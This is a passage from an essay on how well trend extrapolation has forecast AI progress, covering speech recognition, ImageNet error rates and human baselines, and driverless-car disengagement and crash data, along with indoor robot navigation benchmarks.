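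Individual experts changed their minds faster. In January 2014 Xuedong Huang of Microsoft and his two co-authors gave the field 40 years to pass the Turing test, with the ultimate goal of matching human speech recognition in everyday situations. Two years later Huang said that recognition would reach parity with people within three years, according to Moore's timeline of the field, *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*. Microsoft announced parity nine months later. The difference in goals explains some of the change. Huang had also wrongly predicted in December 2015 that computers would understand people perfectly in less than five years.

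### The 2017 forecast and speech outside the laboratory

In early 2017, a few months after Microsoft's announcement, Brundage gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved by the end of the year. He meant that on most recognised benchmarks, such as seven of ten that experts might suggest, machines would do better than the average person and compete with teams of people.

Brundage marked the forecast as false. Companies had claimed superhuman results on a few more benchmarks, but noise, accents and several people talking at once still caused too many errors. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017), published that October, likewise argued that recognisers worked for some people most of the time and needed to work for everyone all of the time. As with Montezuma's Revenge, Brundage had trusted an optimistic expert instead of extrapolating from past results. Extrapolating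 the error rate on Switchboard would also have misled him, since it was about to cross the human baseline.

Brundage also wondered whether a greater effort to collect data would have made his forecast come true. The largest training sets then contained about 20,000 hours of transcribed speech, and he thought a few hundred thousand hours might be needed to find out. Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours, was a fair test of that idea. The extra data helped greatly with unfamiliar recordings, but error rates still differed widely between conditions. The 2022 model had an error rate of 13.8% on Switchboard and 17.6% on CallHome, without special training for either. Its error rate was 25.5% on recordings of dinner parties, 16.9% on meetings where each person wore a microphone, and 36.4% on meetings recorded with a single distant microphone.

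More recent systems have narrowed some of these gaps. In July 2025 the chip company NVIDIA released Canary-Qwen, trained on 234,000 hours of speech. The table compares it with the 2023 version of Whisper on three English tests from a public leaderboard.

| Test | Whisper, 2023 | Canary-Qwen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear audiobook speech | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Company earnings calls, with many accents | 11.3% | 10.5% |
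| Meetings, with a microphone for each person | 16.0% | 10.2% |

The large gain on meetings is partly due to NVIDIA giving extra weight during training to recordings from the same collection of meetings. Progress on the accented calls was much smaller. The meeting test also avoids the hardest part of group conversation, since each speaker has a separate microphone.

*Speech Recognition Benchmarks* (2026), from Codesota, a site that collects benchmark results, reports that the best error rates on clear audiobook speech were 1.5–2% by April 2026. The reference transcripts contain mistakes at close to that rate, so the test can show little further progress. Codesota puts error rates for noisy, accented and multilingual speech at two to three times those for clean speech. In NVIDIA's results, earnings calls and meetings had more than six times the error rate of audiobooks. These harder tests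 have no human baseline measured as carefully as IBM's for Switchboard, so there is no firm date for machines matching human accuracy on them.

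## Image recognition: the ImageNet error curve before and after 2012

Image recognition is the task of naming what a picture shows. Its best-known progress curve comes from ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million labelled photographs. Researchers held a yearly contest on part of this database, and between 2010 and 2017 the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% to 2.25%. The usual human baseline, an error of 5.1%, comes from one person.

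### Slow gains before 2012

Before ImageNet, the main contest was PASCAL VOC, which began in the mid-2000s. Programs had to decide whether a photograph contained a given kind of object and, in a harder task, locate it. In some years the organisers ran new programs on old pictures, which made scores from different years comparable. Grace noted from these results that progress in locating objects was slow in 2011 and that some scores fell.

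In May 2012 the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that, with important exceptions, software for most vision and language tasks levels off "considerably below human abilities" and then improves extremely slowly. In a later email, which Grace quotes, he said that an almost trivial method usually gets a fairly good score, and a moderate amount of work improves it noticeably. A huge effort with more data and statistical tuning then adds a little, and after that the returns keep shrinking. Davis drew mostly on work with language, so his account was weaker evidence about vision, where an exception came five months after his paper.

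### AlexNet and the size of the jump

Teams in the ImageNet contest trained their programs on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with an error of 16.4%, or 15.3% with more ImageNet pictures in the training data. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a paper by the contest's organisers, the runner-up had an error of 26.2%, slightly higher than the previous year's winning error.

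The Toronto program, AlexNet, was a convolutional neural network. Such a network passes small filters over a picture to detect simple patterns such as edges, and its later layers combine these into larger shapes. Yann LeCun, who had developed networks of this kind decades earlier, credited the victory to a very efficient program for graphics processors. That program let the team train a network in about a week on a single machine, and they spent eight months trying ways to improve the results.

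A large set of labelled pictures was also necessary. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, recalling that before it people "did not believe in data". But the runner-up could train on the same pictures, so data alone can't explain a gap of ten points. Nobody could have predicted the gap from the 2010 and 2011 contest scores, because no one had yet entered a large network trained on graphics processors.

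How far AlexNet was above the trend depends on the scale used for the error rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress at the earlier rate for the raw error rate, four for its logarithm and six for its reciprocal (one divided by the error). The first figure can be checked from the winning error rate, which fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. The second drop equals almost four years of progress at the earlier rate. One year of progress was expected, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend.

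All of these figures fall short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a large discontinuity, but they rest on an earlier trend of only two results. No other team in 2012 beat the 2011 record. If 2012 counts as a year without progress for the older methods, their average gain drops to 1.2 points a year, and AlexNet's lead over them equals about eight years of progress on the raw scale and ten on the log scale. The contest data alone are not enough to determine which estimate is better.

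Other teams adopted the method almost at once, and in 2013 the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. More teams also took part. There were 24 in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and 36 in 2014. The faster progress after 2012 therefore reflects more effort as well as a better method.

### A slowdown that depended on the scale

The table's winning errors up to 2014 come from the organisers' paper, and those for 2015 and 2017 come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). On the log scale, a fall of one unit means the error has halved.

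| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall since the row above | Error on a log scale (base 2) | Fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | 4.82 | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 points | 4.69 | 0.13 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 points | 4.04 | 0.65 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 points | 3.55 | 0.49 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 points | 2.74 | 0.80 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 points | 1.84 | 0.91 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 1.3 points | 1.17 | 0.67 |

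In her 2017 survey of AI progress, Sarah Constantin charted image-recognition accuracy, which rose dramatically in 2012 and then levelled off. She suggested that accuracy might follow an S-shaped curve and that deep learning might be near its limits in vision. She later withdrew the claim of a slowdown, because gains in accuracy must shrink as it approaches 100%. When she used the negative logarithm of the error instead, progress from 2010 to 2016 looked roughly linear, apart from the jump in 2012.

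In percentage points, the 2012 gain was almost twice as large as any later one, but in log units the gains of 2014 and 2015 were both larger. On the log scale, AlexNet looks more like the start of a steeper trend than a single leap. That trend averaged 0.73 log units a year from 2012 to 2015.

Constantin's correction was right for the years she described, but her first conclusion soon became true on both scales. From 2015 to 2017 the error fell by only 0.33 log units a year, less than half the earlier rate. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) argued that ImageNet was almost solved by the top-5 measure, which would explain the slowdown. Five people looked at each picture that a network had got wrong, together with the network's answer. When any answer that at least four of them agreed with was counted as correct, the error rates fell drastically, because many pictures contain more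 than one valid category. For example, "wing" is a reasonable answer for a picture labelled "airliner".

In a second post on her blog, srconstantin, Constantin charted the log error for six image benchmarks. Most rose over time and some were clearly linear, but she named MNIST, a test of handwritten digits, as a possible exception. In her figures, the best MNIST error halved from about 0.8% to 0.4% in the five years after 1998, then took up to 15 more years to halve again. A log scale removes the slowdown caused by the 100% limit on accuracy but still shows any other slowdown.

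The choice of scale affected forecasts less than whether the data included 2012. The next table shows when the winning error would have reached 5.1% if it had followed a straight line through the first and last results.

| Results used | Line through the error rates | Line through their logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 and 2011 | 2020 | 2029 |
| 2010 to 2012 | 2014 | 2016 |
| 2010 to 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |

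The error rate fell below that 5.1% level in 2015. A forecast from the first two contests would have been five or 14 years too late, depending on the scale, while one made after AlexNet would have been off by about a year on either scale. These forecast dates rely on hindsight, because nobody published the 5.1% figure until 2014.

### The person behind the human baseline

Andrej Karpathy, who co-wrote the organisers' paper, tested himself to measure the human baseline. He built an interface that listed all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and practised on 500 images. He then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, choosing five categories for each. He got 5.1% wrong, while GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, got 6.8% of the same images wrong.

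The 5.1% is based on 1,500 images, so chance alone makes it uncertain by about one percentage point in either direction. The difference between people is much larger. Another annotator, who had practised on 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. In almost half of these mistakes, the annotator had not noticed that the correct category was on the list.

People and programs also failed on different pictures. Karpathy made 37% of his mistakes on fine distinctions, such as those between the more than 120 breeds of dog, and another 24% because he overlooked a category. Much of the human error therefore came from not knowing a long list of names, which has little to do with eyesight. Fine distinctions accounted for only 7% of GoogLeNet's errors. It more often missed small or thin objects, or failed on photographs with a colour filter.

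AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) adds a baseline for people with no practice. Five people tried Karpathy's interface without a time limit and scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The table shows the first contest winner to beat each of these human results.

| Human result | Top-5 error | First winner below it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of five untrained people | 26% | 2011 |
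| Median of five untrained people | 19% | 2012 |
| Annotator with 100 practice images | 12.0% | 2013 |
| Best of five untrained people | 11% | 2014 |
| Karpathy, with 500 practice images | 5.1% | 2015 |
| Karpathy or the other annotator right | 2.4% | 2017 |

The last row comes from 204 images that both annotators labelled, and it favours them because together they had ten guesses per image instead of five.

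AI Impacts concludes that programs took over 14 years to reach the untrained median, counting from 1998 or earlier, and then three years to reach Karpathy's level. Chess programs took at least 40 years to cross the human range. The comparison favors image recognition because people don't train from childhood on ImageNet's categories, as some do on chess. Karpathy practiced on 500 images, which would take just over eight hours at a minute each. An expert with years of practice might have set a much lower error rate, and programs would then have taken longer to cross the range.

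*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015) made the first published claim to have beaten Karpathy's score. It warned that this result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

### New photographs and corrected labels

Five years later, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) made a more careful comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They objected to the top-5 measure because it can make hard distinctions trivial. ImageNet has exactly five categories of turtle, so a program that recognizes a turtle can list all five and be certain of being marked correct. They instead allowed one guess and accepted any category that was in the picture. To determine the valid categories, three of them spent three months checking the answers of 72 programs on about 40,000 images.

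Five of the researchers then trained themselves on 3,000 other images and wrote a 400-page labelling guide. Their test contained 1,000 of the usual ImageNet images and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer set that some of the same researchers collected by closely following the original procedure.

| | Usual ImageNet pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained people | 91.9–97.3% | 91.1–96.7% |
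| Best program of 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 84.2% | 75.7% |

The best program beat two of the five people on the usual pictures but lost to all five on the new ones, because every program got worse on the new pictures while the people did about equally well on both sets. All five people helped write the study, and three had seen the test images while checking labels, though they then took a six-month break. Memory probably doesn't explain the human scores, since the two who had never seen the images scored 95.7% and 97.3% on the usual pictures.

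Shankar and colleagues also found that the five people were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the programs of early 2015, when researchers first announced superhuman results. By this test, programs overtook people in about 2020 rather than 2015 on the usual pictures, and later still on new ones. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports that the best models later exceeded 97% on a similar measure, about the level of the best person in the 2020 study. Nearly half of their remaining "mistakes" were in fact correct, but reviewers found 40% obviously wrong.

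Two studies seem to disagree about whether the long fall in error reflected a real improvement in vision. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested programs on a new set of pictures and reports that their ranking hardly changed, and that each point gained on the old test brought more than a point on the new one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* reports that recent gains were much smaller when people relabelled the old pictures by a better procedure. Both can be true, because the new pictures were labelled by a copy of the original process, so a program that had learned the quirks of that process would benefit on both sets. The ranking of the programs is therefore good evidence of progress, but the last few points of accuracy are not.

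The labels contain more errors than the organisers believed. In 2014 they estimated that 0.3% were wrong, based on five bad labels among Karpathy's 1,500 pictures. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 pictures that researchers normally use for testing and judged about 12% of the labels incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. They traced one photograph of a "Saharan horned viper" to a biologist in Utah and found that it showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same. The two estimates cover different pictures, and Volkov's team also redefined some categories, but these differences are unlikely to explain a fortyfold gap.

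A program can reach an error of 2.25% despite so many wrong labels partly because its five guesses can include both the true category and the official one. Programs trained on ImageNet can also learn its common labeling mistakes. Correcting the labels raised the score of EVA-02, a leading program trained on ImageNet, by only 0.05 points, while OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 gained 5.1 points.

### How fast the necessary computing power fell

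Researchers also use ImageNet results to estimate algorithmic progress, by measuring how much computing power a program needs to reach a fixed score. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. The requirement halved about every 16 months. At the traditional rate of Moore's law, hardware would have become 11 times more efficient over the same seven years.

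The estimated saving in computation from better algorithms depends on the target accuracy. An old method can reach an easy target with a moderately larger computer, so the saving seems small. For a target near today's record, the old method might need an almost unlimited amount of computation, so the saving looks enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the computation needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while for 88% the halving time was less than one month.

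To avoid choosing a single target accuracy, they fitted a model to more than a hundred published systems, predicting accuracy from computing power, the number of training pictures and the year. They estimated that the computing power needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every nine months cuts the requirement by a factor of about 650, compared with about 10 at 25 months and 2 million at four months.

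Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much each cause contributed to rising accuracy. Each cause's share depends on the order in which the causes are changed in the model, so they averaged over every order. Better algorithms accounted for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, and more computing power for the rest. From AlexNet to a much larger network called ViT-e, algorithms accounted for 42%, computing power for 44% and extra data for 15%. The roughly equal split between algorithms and computing power resembles Grace's estimate for other areas, but the two measurements differ because computing power here grew through higher spending as well as better chips. Anyone who extended the later part of the curve was therefore partly assuming that budgets would keep growing.

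### One benchmark and the rest of vision

Naming a picture's category is only one visual task, and even within the ImageNet contest, tasks improved at different speeds. From 2011 to 2014, the winning error fell from 25.8% to 6.7% for naming pictures, and from 42.5% to 25.3% for naming an object and drawing a box around it. On a base-2 log scale, the error fell by 0.65 units a year for naming and 0.25 for the task with boxes. If those rates had continued after 2014, the error would have reached 5% in 2015 for naming and in 2023 for the task with boxes.

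By 2026 the strongest general AI models could answer questions about pictures, read text in them and reason about what they showed, but they were not the best at ImageNet's original task. With one guess per picture and Volkov and colleagues' corrected labels, GPT-5.4 scored 77.6% and EVA-02 scored 91.4%. The lowest-scoring of the five people in the 2020 study got 91.9%. The two studies used different labels, but the 14-point gap between that person and GPT-5.4 is too large for the labels alone to explain. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but a forecaster who took the 2015 result to mean that AI had overtaken people at vision would not have expected a leading general model to score so low on the same pictures 11 years later.

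Small changes to the task can also reverse the programs' ranking. When Volkov's team showed each object without its surroundings, EVA-02's accuracy fell to 58.0%, while that of Gemma 4, one of Google's general models, fell only from 75.4% to 59.7%, leaving it slightly ahead. On 284 pictures where a program has to read text to identify the object, GPT-5.4 scored 87.3% and EfficientNetV2, a specialised network, scored 82.0%, although EfficientNetV2 led by 11 points across all pictures with a single valid label. All the programs did worse on drawings, toys and other imitations of real objects than on pictures in general.

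Volkov and colleagues did not test people on these variations, so they cannot show how well humans would do. The HumanVQA experiments of 2026 directly compared models with people on questions about pictures. Most of the models still failed to beat people who had unlimited time, more than a decade after the ImageNet curve crossed its baseline.

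## Navigation: driverless cars and indoor robots

Driverless cars have had no yearly contest like the one in image recognition, where every program was tested on the same pictures. DARPA organised three races between 2004 and 2007, and after that forecasters had to rely on company announcements and the test reports that companies file in California.

### Three races and the forecasts that followed

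In 2000 the US Congress set a goal for a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. DARPA offered prizes to speed up the research.

| Race | Course | Starters | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | 7.4 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | Stanford, in just under 7 hours |
| November 2007 | 60 miles of mock city streets | 11 | 6 | Carnegie Mellon, in just over 4 hours |

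The best distance rose 18-fold in 19 months, but once a car had finished the course, distance could no longer measure progress. The 2007 race was a harder kind of test because cars had to obey traffic rules and merge with other vehicles, though they met no pedestrians. Two of the six finishers, from MIT and Cornell, bumped into each other at low speed. The race was 60 miles long, about two days' driving for an average American, so it could show that a car was able to handle city streets but not how often it would crash on them.

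Google hired leading members of the winning teams and began its own project in 2009, which became the company Waymo in 2016. Predictions with specific dates followed from across the industry and from governments.

| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
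| Nissan, 2013 | Several affordable self-driving models on sale by 2020 | Nissan sold none |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | Ford gave up on the project in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Almost all rides still had human drivers |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
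| Philip Hammond, British finance minister, 2017 | Driverless cars on British roads by 2021 | Parliament passed the main law to permit them in 2024 |
| General Motors, 2017 | A large driverless taxi service in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in each car |

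All of these dates were too early. Brin and General Motors missed by about three years, if a service in one city counts. Most of the others promised cars for sale or service on a national scale, which is much harder. Most of the eight predictions were plans announced by people who needed investors, customers or voters to believe in them. None was made by extrapolating a trend, so their failure is poor evidence about how well extrapolation works.

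### Miles per disengagement

Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report their disengagements, the occasions when the technology fails or a test driver has to take over for safety. In 2020 these reports were still the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States, according to Claims Journal (2020). Observers used them to track progress over time by dividing the miles driven by the number of disengagements, and the result grew.

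Waymo has the longest useful series. Waymo (2016) reported 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles for the first period, which lasted 14 months, and 124 in 635,868 miles for the second. Waymo (2019) gives the next two figures, and *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gives those for 2019 and 2020. The last column of the table shows the values of an exponential curve fitted to the six results up to 2020.

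| Reporting year | Miles per disengagement | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 | 1,800 |
| 2016 | 5,128 | 3,200 |
| 2017 | 5,595 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 9,700 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 16,900 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 29,400 |
| 2021 | about 8,000 | 51,000 |
| 2023 | 17,311 | 155,000 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | 471,000 |

The fitted curve grows by a factor of 1.74 a year. To turn it into a crossing date, a forecaster needs a human crash rate. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from an American insurers' research institute, calculated one for the areas where Waymo ran driverless cars between 2021 and 2024. Leaving out motorways, human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one every 246,000 miles. Then

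years remaining = log(246,000 / 29,400) / log(1.74) = 3.8

This puts the crossing in the spring of 2024, counting from the middle of the 2020 reporting year. Without the first result, the growth factor drops to 1.55 and the date moves to the second half of 2025. A forecaster in early 2019, with only the first four results, would have calculated a factor of 1.94 and projected the crossing for around the end of 2022.

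The series never reached that point. It fell by almost three quarters in 2021, and by 2025 it had not returned to its 2020 level. The curve's value for 2025 is 24 times too high.

### Why the date misleads

Nobody knows what share of disengagements would have become crashes without the driver's intervention. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites simulations by Google and Waymo in which about one in five of the reported manual takeovers would have ended in a collision if the driver had done nothing. If that held for every disengagement, the cars would need only 49,000 miles between disengagements to match human drivers, and the projected date for reaching that level would be almost three years earlier, in 2021.

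Actual accidents are much rarer than disengagements. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an analysis of California's first reports that found one accident per 178 disengagements. At that ratio, Waymo's fitted curve crosses the human baseline at around the time the records begin. But the ratio applies to cars with an alert test driver who is there to prevent accidents. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* reports that none of the 2,578 disengagements in 2016 led to an accident.

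Companies also have a lot of freedom in what they count as a disengagement. Waymo's cars switched out of self-driving mode many thousands of times in 2016, and the company judged all but 124 of these events to be routine or otherwise outside California's definition. To decide which takeovers mattered for safety, it replayed them in a simulator and predicted what the car would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) uses a looser definition, in which a disengagement is any event that ends automated driving.

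In the 2016 report, disengagements in which the system detected its own failure, such as a broken wire or an odd sensor reading, fell from 0.64 to 0.07 per thousand miles. Those in which the test driver stepped in fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. Almost all of that year's fourfold improvement was therefore in equipment reliability, and driving skill may have improved much less. A line through the two totals reaches the human crash rate in 2019, while a line through the driver takeovers alone reaches it in about 2033.

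Comparisons between companies are even weaker. Brad Templeton, a former consultant to Google's car team, calls disengagements "a messy statistic" in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, because teams report different things and some events matter much more than others. In the 2025 data, according to Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, Zoox drove 60,682 miles per disengagement, three times as far as Waymo. Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles to 646 in one year. These figures are not enough to conclude that Zoox had the better driving system or that Nuro's had become three times worse. The DMV does not intend the reports for comparing companies.

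Routes and vehicles change from year to year as well. Waymo's early testing was mostly on suburban streets around Mountain View, and it later said it deliberately looked for difficult places. Hawkins reports in *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California* that the drop in 2021, when Waymo recorded 292 disengagements, came after it introduced a new vehicle.

Disengagement reports developed a more serious problem once the technology began to work. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) explains that companies need not report disengagements for cars that operate under a deployment permit. When Waymo moved its most dependable driving into commercial service, those miles dropped out of the data, leaving only the driving it still wanted to test. The curve therefore flattened partly because the cars had succeeded,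 but a forecaster who took it at face value would have concluded that progress had stalled. The DMV now proposes to replace disengagement reports with other measures, including hard braking, traffic violations and cars that get stuck.

Waymo's 2020 figure, the highest in its series, is based on only 21 disengagements, so chance alone could easily have produced anything from 20,000 to 48,000 miles per disengagement that year. Crashes are rarer, and fatal crashes are far rarer still. Driving 740,000 miles without a police-reportable crash would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less often than people do. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take about 136 million miles without one, based on the rate Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers, and no company could have driven that far with test drivers on board.

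### Tesla owners' data and METR's time horizons

California's figures don't include Tesla. Its Full Self-Driving software needs constant human supervision, so the state treats it as driver assistance and doesn't require Tesla to report on it. Some owners volunteer their own data on a public website, recording their trips, the software version and each time they took over. The entries cover ordinary journeys in many places, which is an advantage over a company's test routes. But the volunteers choose which drives to log and which takeovers to count as critical, and they may like the product more than most owners do.

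METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used these crowd-sourced data in July 2025 to compare progress in driving with progress elsewhere. It measures progress by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes with 50% reliability. The horizon for software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR wanted to know whether other domains showed a similar trend.

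Driving has no separate tasks to time, so METR converted the distance between disengagements into driving time. For example, a hypothetical car that averages 100 miles between disengagements at 30 miles an hour averages 200 minutes between them. If disengagements are equally likely at every moment, the chance of completing a drive of t minutes without one is e^(−t/200). That chance is 50% when t is 139 minutes, which is the car's time horizon.

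METR estimated that Tesla's horizon was doubling about every 20 months. Waymo's disengagement curve from 2016 to 2020 grew at almost the same rate. Horizons grew much faster in the other domains METR looked at, doubling every two to six months for mathematics contests, science questions and programming. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning but were growing about as fast. METR warned that the result for any single benchmark was noisy.

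METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably range over several orders of magnitude. A 50% threshold is also harder to interpret in driving than in programming, because a programmer can discard a failed attempt and run the model again, while a driver can't undo a crash. By the same formula, an ordinary human driver at 30 miles an hour has a 50% chance of going almost 5,700 hours without a police-reported crash, so the threshold doesn't mean that a driver is only half reliable. Doubling Tesla's horizon from two hours to four is real progress, but it is a small part of the distance to a car that needs no supervisor.

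### What the crash records show

Driverless mileage grew quickly after 2022. The CPUC, which regulates passenger services in California, recorded fewer than 10,000 driverless passenger miles in a typical quarter before December 2022 and more than two million in a single quarter of 2024. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and almost 9 million in Atlanta.

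These miles allow a direct comparison of crash rates, which makes disengagements unnecessary. Waymo compares its record with police data for human drivers in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

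The figures count every crash, regardless of fault. In the first row, Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes, against an expected 58 for human drivers. The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against an expected 404, but 88 rear-end crashes, against an expected 169. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, describes the method.

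The insurers' study is a valuable check on Waymo's assessment of its own cars. The comparison with human drivers is difficult mainly because Waymo must report tiny scrapes that no human driver would mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 977 incidents involving self-driving cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such reportable crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate (95% interval 60% to 75%). The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases as reportable.

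The two sources disagree most about San Francisco. Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate there at 6.71 per million miles, while the insurers' researchers, Teoh and colleagues, put it at 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area and did not adjust for unreported injuries. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, since crowded streets are more dangerous, but they make a large difference in San Francisco, where its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by its own method and 76% fewer by Teoh and colleagues' method. Across all cities, the two methods give almost the same reductions, 82% and 81%.

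The injury figures look slightly better than they would if every Waymo vehicle had carried passengers. Nobody was in the Waymo vehicle in almost half of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because crashes that set off an airbag, which do not depend on passengers, fell by a similar amount.

The human baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars, so a careful driver in a new car is a harder standard. Waymo cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The age of the car therefore makes little difference to the comparison. Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober and attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles they drive.

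On this evidence, Waymo's cars had passed the average human driver in their own cities by 2023. That year they had 16 police-reportable crashes over roughly nine million miles, while human drivers would have had about 37 over the same distance. The forecast from the disengagement curve, 2024, was right only by luck, because Waymo's reported distance between disengagements in 2025 was still less than a tenth of the distance between human crashes.

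The published comparisons exclude motorways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The cars can still request advice from remote staff in confusing situations. Deaths are too rare to support a conclusion yet. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

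The results also cover only one company. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for any other operator because none published enough mileage data. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Waymo has had serious incidents too. In 2026, federal investigators opened an inquiry after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

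### Robots indoors

Indoor navigation researchers mostly test their programs in simulators built from 3D scans of real buildings. A simulated robot can get years of practice in a few days, and every team can use the same rooms, so the progress curves are cleaner than those for driverless cars.

The easiest task is to reach a given coordinate in an unfamiliar building. In 2019 researchers at Facebook and their partners trained a program on 2.5 billion steps of simulated experience, and it reached almost every target by a route close to the shortest. It had depth vision and a sensor that gave its exact position. When organisers of a yearly contest removed the position sensor and made the robot's movements imprecise, success rates fell sharply. The best result was 71% until 2022, when Ruslan Partsey and colleagues raised it to 94% with a program that better estimated its own motion from camera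 images.

Finding an object, such as a chair or a bed, is harder because the robot must recognise the object and guess which room to search. The winner of a 2020 contest succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts. By 2023 the best programs found the object about 65% of the time, though in a different set of buildings. People steering the simulated robot by keyboard succeeded in about 94% of attempts in an earlier set of buildings.

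Researchers usually test how well a program follows spoken directions by giving it a written version, such as an instruction to leave the bedroom, turn left and stop by the sofa. Peter Anderson and colleagues introduced the standard test in 2018. People reached the right place 86% of the time and the first program 20%. By 2023 the best program had reached 80%. A straight line through the first and last program scores reaches the human score in mid-2024, and a line through the logarithm of the error reaches it in early 2025.

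Both dates apply only to the simulator. In 2020, Anderson and colleagues tested a program of this kind on a real robot in an office. The program had succeeded in 56% of simulated trials. On the robot, it succeeded in 47% of trials with a map prepared in advance and 23% without one.

The size of the gap between simulation and the real world depends on the method. Theophile Gervet and colleagues sent robots to find objects in six real homes. A single neural network that turned camera images directly into movements succeeded 77% of the time in simulation but only 23% in the homes, because real images looked too different from the simulated ones. A system with separate parts for recognising objects, building a map and choosing where to explore succeeded 90% of the time in the homes. Its object recogniser had been trained on ordinary photographs, which resemble what a robot's camera sees in a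 real room.

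## Whether major innovations in AI come more or less often than before

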